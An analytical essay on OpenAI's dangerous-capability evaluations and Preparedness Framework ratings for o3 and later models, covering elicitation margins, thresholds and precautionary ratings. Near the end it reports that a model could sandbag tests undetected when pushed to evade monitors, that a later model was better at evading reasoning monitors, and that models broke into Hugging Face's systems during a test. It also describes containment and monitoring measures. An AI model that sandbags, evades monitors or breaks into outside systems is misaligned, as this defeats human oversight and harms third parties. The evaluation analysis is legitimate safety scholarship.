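Researchers call OpenAI's type of argument an inability argument, because it concludes that a model is safe from the fact that it cannot do something dangerous. OpenAI did not set it out formally, but for o3 it would run like this:

1. A model that had reached High would pass certain tests.
2. OpenAI's testing brought out the best that o3 could do.
3. o3 did not pass those tests.
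4. Therefore, o3 was below High.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), most of the work in such an argument is justifying the thresholds and showing that the tests are valid. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI institute, shows how a company could do this for cybersecurity. The company identifies ways an attacker could cause harm, derives a test task from each, specifies the test conditions and connects the results to its overall claim.

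OpenAI published its tests and results but rarely explained how the results support its risk determinations. That explanation matters because nobody can test the real danger directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a biological weapon. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur build one with AI, but they can measure whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. The company then has to argue that the test result is evidence of whether the model could help an amateur build the weapon.

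### Would a High model have passed the tests?

A failed test is only good evidence against a High rating if a High model would rarely fail it. Suppose that, before testing, the chance that a model is High is p. A High model fails the test with probability a, and a model below High fails it with probability b. After a failure, the chance that the model is High is

P(High | fail) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

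Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has a 30% chance of being High before it is tested, and that a model below High would fail the test 90% of the time. If a High model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is High to about 5%. If a High model would fail half the time, a failure lowers that chance only to about 19%.

This step of the argument is fairly strong for self-improvement and for whole cyber operations, because a model with High capability should have reproduced most of the OpenAI pull requests and broken into the practice networks.

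The hacking challenges are less convincing evidence. OpenAI wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional level but did not define sufficient success. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, points out that deep research had scored 70% on the professional challenges without the internet, 11 points more than o3. The SAG had rated deep research Medium, so its verdict on o3 was consistent with that decision. But if the SAG applied a similar standard both times, either the passing score was above 70% or the challenges had little influence on the verdict.

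In biology, OpenAI did not name any test that a model would have to pass to be rated High. The best candidate is ProtocolQA, which gave the clearest evidence against a High rating. But Ho and Berg question its relevance, because the errors in its protocols are artificial and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

### Did o3 fail them?

In cybersecurity and self-improvement, o3 clearly failed the hardest tests. In biology it did well on several, which makes it difficult to argue that it lacks dangerous capabilities there. Ho and Berg explain that poor results on biology tests are reassuring, but good results are ambiguous because the tests leave out so much of the real work. They thought existing tests neither gave strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons nor ruled it out.

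Stein-Perlman rightly objects that OpenAI did not explain how it judges from test scores how much a model would help a novice, or what results would have changed its mind. He goes further, saying that the results seem to suggest o3 had dangerous capabilities, because it nearly saturated one of the four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the others. This is an overstatement, since no version beat the experts' consensus on ProtocolQA or on tacit knowledge.

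### Did the tests show everything o3 could do?

OpenAI took real steps to bring out the models' abilities, including testing helpful-only versions and using custom scaffolds. It is hard to judge how well these worked because OpenAI, like the other two companies that Reed and colleagues examined, did not fully describe its elicitation. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company worried about revealing secrets could show the details to an independent reviewer, who would publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

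They also found that a test's format had hidden some of o3's progress. On SecureBio's virology questions, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% in OpenAI's single-answer format. In the harder format of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio had not yet published that format when OpenAI released the card, but the results show that two models of different ability can get the same score when a test is too easy.

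Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI gave the models only one attempt at its AI research tasks, because users can often try several times and pick the best result. When Google DeepMind rescored its AI research test to allow several attempts, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Several attempts help less when checking each one takes as long as doing the work, so the higher score is not necessarily more realistic.

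### Can a lower bound show that a model is below High?

A "below High" verdict requires an upper bound on what a model can do, but tests provide only a lower bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap, and even good elicitation does not close it.

Let s be the model's score on a valid test, c the score it could reach with the best possible elicitation, and T the score that corresponds to High. Testing shows that

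c ≥ s

If s is at or above T, so is c, and the model is High. If s is below T, c could still be on either side. To conclude that the model is below High, OpenAI also has to assume that better elicitation would add no more than some margin m. The conclusion then follows if

s + m < T

In the card, OpenAI repeated its warning about lower bounds several times, but it gave no margin and did not explain how the warning affected any of the three verdicts.

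Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. On that view, a company that needed certainty could not support any "below High" verdict. *Safety Cases* (2024) takes a more practical view, in which an inability argument can be strong if the model is far enough below the danger level. Its example is OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Nobody can prove that no future scaffold would make GPT-2 dangerous, but the model is so far below the danger level that the lack of proof hardly matters.

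### How large a margin did o3 have?

METR wrote in its report on o3, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that three engineer-weeks of elicitation work had more than doubled o1's result on an early version of its time-horizon measure. METR had not done this work on o3. But even a tenfold increase would bring o3's horizon to only about 15 hours, or two working days, so the self-improvement verdict has a wide margin for error.

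A percentage increase can't be applied to the practice networks, because o3's success rate there was zero. OpenAI's test design does allow the gap to be measured by how much help a model needs. o3 failed even with a rough plan of the attack and succeeded only when given part of the code, so a better scaffold would have had to help more than the plan did. This result was the closest thing to a safety margin in the card, though OpenAI did not present it as one.

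The margins in biology were thin. If the experts' consensus stands in for the unknown thresholds, o3 was 11 points short on ProtocolQA and 3 points short on tacit knowledge, by the scores Mowshowitz gives. Web access alone had added 7 points to the launch candidate's tacit-knowledge score, more than the 3-point gap that remained.

OpenAI could not reasonably have set a margin wide enough to cover the worst known failures of elicitation. Stein-Perlman reports that other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. A margin of 95 points would put almost every model above the threshold. He describes his examples as cherry-picked, so they are evidence that elicitation can fail this badly, but not of how often it does. A company could set a fairer margin for each test by measuring how much older models' scores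 rose when people retested them with better tools.

### What would a pass mark add?

OpenAI could have combined the margin with a pass mark fixed in advance. If High corresponds to a score of T and elicitation might add m points, the company would commit to a deep dive at any score of T − m or higher. For example, if T is 54% and m is 15 points, a score of 39% or more would trigger a deep dive, and the company could not decide after seeing a score of 43% that it was low enough.

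Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish a set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. The set would not be binding, and companies could revise their interpretation as they learned more, but outsiders could see when a company had changed its mind and ask why. OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds in advance, so it would only need to publish them and explain the margin.

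A published pass mark would also help when OpenAI replaces its tests. After the models failed on both practice networks, OpenAI wrote that it had begun building harder ones. Mowshowitz hoped this did not mean that OpenAI would change the standard as models got close to meeting it. A harder test can be a better one, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has improved the test or relaxed its standard.

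A published threshold is of little use if readers can't interpret it. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants with only internet access scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that this would require a score of 125%, which makes sense only if the scale goes beyond 100%. Anthropic did not specify the scale's range.

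### The case for holistic judgment

The SAG can look beyond the indicative thresholds and use what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has reason to want this freedom, since some of its tests were nearly saturated, some may have been contaminated, and o3-mini probably failed one because of trouble with its tools. Applying the thresholds mechanically would sometimes lead OpenAI to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

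Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer a holistic approach while the science is young. One reader who replied to Stein-Perlman defended very high standards for calling a model dangerous, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so high scores exaggerate how useful a model is in practice. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation.

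### The case against it

The critics' main objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a verdict reflects the evidence or what the company wanted to conclude. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to find fault with worrying test results and accept reassuring ones. Ho and Berg note that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or understate risk, because additional safety measures slow them down. These incentives are a reason to ask the SAG for its reasoning in writing, though they do not show that it was biased.

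OpenAI may have given more weight to the risk that scores were too high than to the risk that they were too low. It left out results with web access for the hacking challenges and the reproduction of research papers because of concern about inflated scores. The card's warning that scores might be too low had no visible effect on how OpenAI interpreted them. OpenAI had already made some allowance for low scores by testing helpful-only models, but the card doesn't show that the SAG weighed the two kinds of error against each other.

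The timing of the new framework raises a similar doubt. Mowshowitz asked whether OpenAI would rewrite its rules just before a release if the old ones blocked it. He believed OpenAI had not done this for o3, but added that he would have no way of knowing if it had. The old rules probably would not have blocked o3, so there is little reason to suspect that OpenAI changed them to allow its release.

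OpenAI could keep its discretion and still answer much of this criticism by publishing a short explanation for each category. For biology, it might have written that o3 knew enough to help a novice, but that novices would still fail at the hands-on work. The later laboratory trial gives this argument some support. In April 2025, OpenAI would have had little direct evidence for this judgment, but outsiders could have challenged it. Stein-Perlman thought that explaining how a company interprets its results should be easy, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

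### Who has to prove what?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a company should wait for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards, or add them unless the evidence shows that the model hasn't.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is closer to the first approach, since its safeguard requirements apply to models that reach High. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a deep dive, but the framework does not specify what it should decide if the evidence is still unclear by the release date.

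The better approach depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that safeguards cost C, and that they would prevent an expected loss of L if the model is High. They are worth having when the chance p that the model is High satisfies

p > C / L

If L is ten times C, the company should add the additional safeguards whenever the chance that the model is High exceeds 10%. In the earlier illustration, a failed test left that chance at 5% or 19%, depending on how often a High model would fail. The company should release the model without the additional safeguards at 5% and add them at 19%, although the model is probably below High in both cases. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, but L could be very large compared with C because the framework deals with harms as severe as thousands of deaths.

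Anthropic took the more cautious approach in May 2025, five weeks after the release of o3. Its policy requires stronger protections unless the company has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold for them. Anthropic had not established whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed that threshold, but released it with the protections. They included classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it later found that the model had not crossed the threshold.

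The comparison with o3 is fair because both companies' thresholds concern help to people with a basic technical background, though the definitions are not identical. A model "on the cusp" of High is hard to describe as sufficiently far below it. Under a rule like Anthropic's, OpenAI would probably have had to treat o3 as High in biology or do more testing first. A High rating would have changed less in practice than it might seem, because OpenAI had already added a biological monitor voluntarily. But it would also have required OpenAI to meet its High security standard and show the SAG that the safeguards were sufficient.

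Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, given how little the tests could rule out. But a company that takes such precautions still has to explain which models need them. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without the stronger protections because it had found the model below the threshold. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not explained how it reached that finding either.

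## What did OpenAI decide for later models, and what does that say about the April verdicts?

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, three months after the April verdicts. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 and for AI self-improvement in November 2026. These dates alone don't show whether OpenAI had misjudged o3. The later models may have been more capable, or OpenAI may have started to require less evidence before treating a model as High.

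### Which products relied on the April verdicts?

OpenAI built three more products on o3 within two months of its release. In May 2025 it launched Codex, an agent that writes software, using a version of o3 trained further for that work. It published an addendum to the April system card to cover Codex. It also moved Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to a version of o3. In June it released o3-pro, which is o3 set to reason for longer before answering.

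The framework's coverage rule applies differently to each release. The models in Codex and Operator were derived from a model below High, so by default they needed no extra safety measures. But both products were agents, and OpenAI had committed to assessing agents that substantially extend what AI can do. For o3-pro, the question was whether longer thinking raised the model's abilities enough to call for a new assessment.

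The default is easier to defend in self-improvement, where o3 was far below High, than in biology. o3's best score on tacit laboratory knowledge was only about three points below the experts' consensus, so even a small gain from longer thinking could have closed the gap. Waiting for a significant rise in capability makes little sense when a model is already close to High.

An addendum can contain a full assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model aimed at life-science research, has sections on all three Tracked Categories and lists eight biological tests.

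### Why did the biology rating change within three months?

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models could increase the risk of biological weapons. In July it released ChatGPT agent and rated it High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages, has preserved OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-5, released in August. The company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to take a precautionary approach.

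OpenAI could have written the same about o3. It had no definitive evidence in April either, and it believed its models were on the cusp of giving novices that help. It reported a model in this position as below High in April but was treating one as High by August, though the text of the framework had not changed. OpenAI had stopped waiting for evidence that a model had crossed the threshold and was instead treating a model as High unless it could show that the model hadn't.

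Later test results allow a rough check on how close o3 was to the biology threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives indicative thresholds for four biology tests, three of which are versions of tests OpenAI had used for o3. The April card gave no such thresholds. These date from September 2026, and OpenAI may have used others in April 2025.

| Test | Threshold | Best o3 score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
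|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, in the harder format | 31% | 44% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | About 43% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | About 77% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36% | Not tested | 48% | 63% |

The virology score for o3 comes from Reed and colleagues and is for the format in which a model must find every correct statement. The other two o3 scores are calculated from the gaps Mowshowitz gave. The thresholds for ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge match the expert scores OpenAI published in April, so OpenAI may already have been using those thresholds then.

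By these standards, o3 would have passed one of the three tests it was given. That pass is weak evidence for a High rating, because the older o1 would also have passed, with 35%. o3 fell short on the other two tests, though only narrowly on tacit knowledge. These results support OpenAI's description of its models as close to the High threshold.

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat it as High. But Astra failed ProtocolQA, with almost the same score as o3. That test had provided the clearest evidence in April 2025 that o3 was below High, yet nearly seventeen months later it would not have distinguished o3 from a model that OpenAI treated as High.

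The two ProtocolQA scores are not strictly comparable, because o3's best score came from a helpful-only version with web access, while Astra sometimes refused to answer. Astra's score may also understate its ability. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors, though that is not evidence that it did so on ProtocolQA.

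Astra's score on the tacit knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes to get a cautious upper estimate, which raised the score from 63% to 90%. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the 44 it answered, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. OpenAI's method therefore probably didn't change whether Astra passed the threshold. It corrects only for refusals, not for what better prompts or tools might add.

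TroubleshootingBench partly addresses Ho and Berg's objection that ProtocolQA uses artificial errors in protocols that an attacker could look up. For the newer test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and made up realistic mistakes in carrying them out. The threshold is the 80th percentile score among 12 experts. OpenAI thinks the test may be nearly saturated and is considering retiring it, along with the tacit knowledge test.

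Even for Astra, OpenAI wrote that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". It had still not shown that a model gives novices the help the threshold describes, so the later High ratings don't prove that o3 was High. But they suggest that OpenAI would have treated o3 as High if it had taken the same precautionary approach in April.

The best-supported explanation for the new rating is that OpenAI changed its standard of proof, which mattered because o3's generation was already close to the threshold. ChatGPT agent may also have been more dangerous than o3 because it could do more on a computer. But o3 did about as well as the agent in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests that July, and OpenAI explained GPT-5's rating as a precaution, without citing a measured jump in biological ability.

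The precautionary rating mattered because a High model needs safeguards that OpenAI has shown to be sufficient. Outsiders can test such safeguards, as SecureBio did for a later model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the separate biological classifiers switched off, that rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

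### What did it take to reach High in cybersecurity?

OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. That model was apparently GPT-5.3 Codex, because OpenAI based the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March, on those it had introduced for GPT-5.3 Codex. Axios reported that OpenAI had been planning since at least December 2025 as though each new model could reach High. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High in both cybersecurity and biology, including the smallest and cheapest.

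OpenAI's December 2025 assessment of GPT-5.2-Codex, made before the first High rating, supports the April verdict on o3. GPT-5.2-Codex completed both practice networks that o3 had failed, and OpenAI still placed it below High. If OpenAI applied roughly the same standard in April and December, o3 was clearly below that standard.

OpenAI may instead have made the threshold stricter, since its December interpretation was more demanding than the framework's wording. GPT-5.2-Codex could then have met the original definition and still been rated below High. This possibility weakens the comparison as evidence about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where OpenAI's argument that o3 fell below High was already less convincing. It matters less for whole attacks, because o3 could not complete even the easier network without being given part of the solution.

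Direct comparisons became harder as the tests changed. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag challenges because models had saturated them. Astra's cybersecurity assessment used none of OpenAI's own tests from April 2025.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested the same three kinds of skill in both years, but used 36 challenges for o3 and 22 for Astra. The average success rate rose from 29% for o3 to 100% for Astra, both in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and in network attacks. The rate in evading detection hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. The challenges may have differed in difficulty, but the first two increases seem too large to reflect only a change in how OpenAI rated its models.

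### Did Astra meet the definition of Critical?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

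In one test, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra had to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI suspected this was partly because the model's training data included old vulnerabilities. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead.

OpenAI then built a version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

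OpenAI's most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the runs for safety but could not give Astra ideas or steer its research. The model could use up to 64 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the task.

Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

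Astra searched for flaws, built the attacks and carried them out without expert guidance. By contrast, Heelan directed the search in which o3 found the Linux flaw in 2025, checked the reports himself, and described no working attack.

It is less clear that Astra met the full definition of Critical. One way to meet it requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described two systems, a browser and an operating system, and withheld their names because the flaws might still be unpatched.

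Irregular's results suggest a lower ability. On its test with real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI attacked different targets, so their findings don't contradict each other, but outsiders can't check the findings that favour a Critical rating.

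OpenAI was unsure how to rate Astra and chose the higher rating, as it had done in biology since July 2025. It had not done so for o3. However, the two models' cybersecurity capabilities are so far apart that a change in the standard of proof can't explain much of the difference between their ratings.

### When did a model reach High in self-improvement?

GPT-6 Astra remained below High in this category in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and kept GPT-6.2 Sol below. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-6.2 Astra as the first High-rated model it was deploying externally, which does not rule out an earlier internal model at High. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the rating instead of dodging it.

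The September verdict helps in judging the one on o3. In the most realistic of the five tests, GPT-6 Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra solved 32 (78%), which OpenAI reported was below its indicative threshold for High.

OpenAI used none of its five o3 tests for GPT-6 Astra, so the two models' scores can't be compared directly. But o3 had failed at more than half of OpenAI's ordinary code changes, even with a description of each, so it was far from meeting a standard that GPT-6 Astra did not meet.

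That standard may have been too strict. By mid-August 2026, agents were already working far more hours than people in OpenAI's research organisation. This doesn't show that OpenAI had already crossed the threshold, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of an engineer's, but it makes the September verdict harder to accept on test scores alone. A much lower standard would still have left o3 below High, since most researchers made only modest use of coding agents long after its release.

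The framework requires better security at this level. With GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. Mowshowitz did not expect these extra steps to be enough if they mattered most. He also noted that in some tests the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

### Did OpenAI halt development at Critical?

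Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but apparently had not done so. When it announced Astra's rating on 1 September 2026, it still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its April 2025 announcement. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further.

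In practice, OpenAI paused parts of its work instead of stopping all of it:

- After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- On 7 August, when it could not rule out a Critical rating, it paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.
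- On 18 August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still paused, and its largest planned training run was on hold while smaller ones continued.
- On 28 August, it restarted a large run that it had paused, but it kept holding back some smaller experiments.

On a literal reading, the instruction to halt may never have applied, because OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day that it announced the possible Critical rating. It formally gave Astra that rating only after several weeks of work on safeguards. But on 18 August it had only "started implementing" some of the stronger requirements, and work on Astra that met OpenAI's rules continued. A reader who expected "halt" to mean a complete stop would have reason to object.

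The pauses were still disruptive, and OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating. The framework had no explicit instructions for a model that might be Critical, so OpenAI was stricter here than the framework required. It encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated the computers that ran it and monitored the model whenever it was used with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. If the monitoring system raised its highest alert and staff could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

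The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in rules that focus on release, because it happened while agents were running a cybersecurity test, not while customers were using a product. Based on later tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards it was then using for released products would have prevented the break-in. Under version 2 of the framework, a High cybersecurity rating requires protection against a model's own misbehaviour only when a company uses the model internally at large scale.

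In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

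A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It covers some dangers that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework removed or left without thresholds in April 2025.
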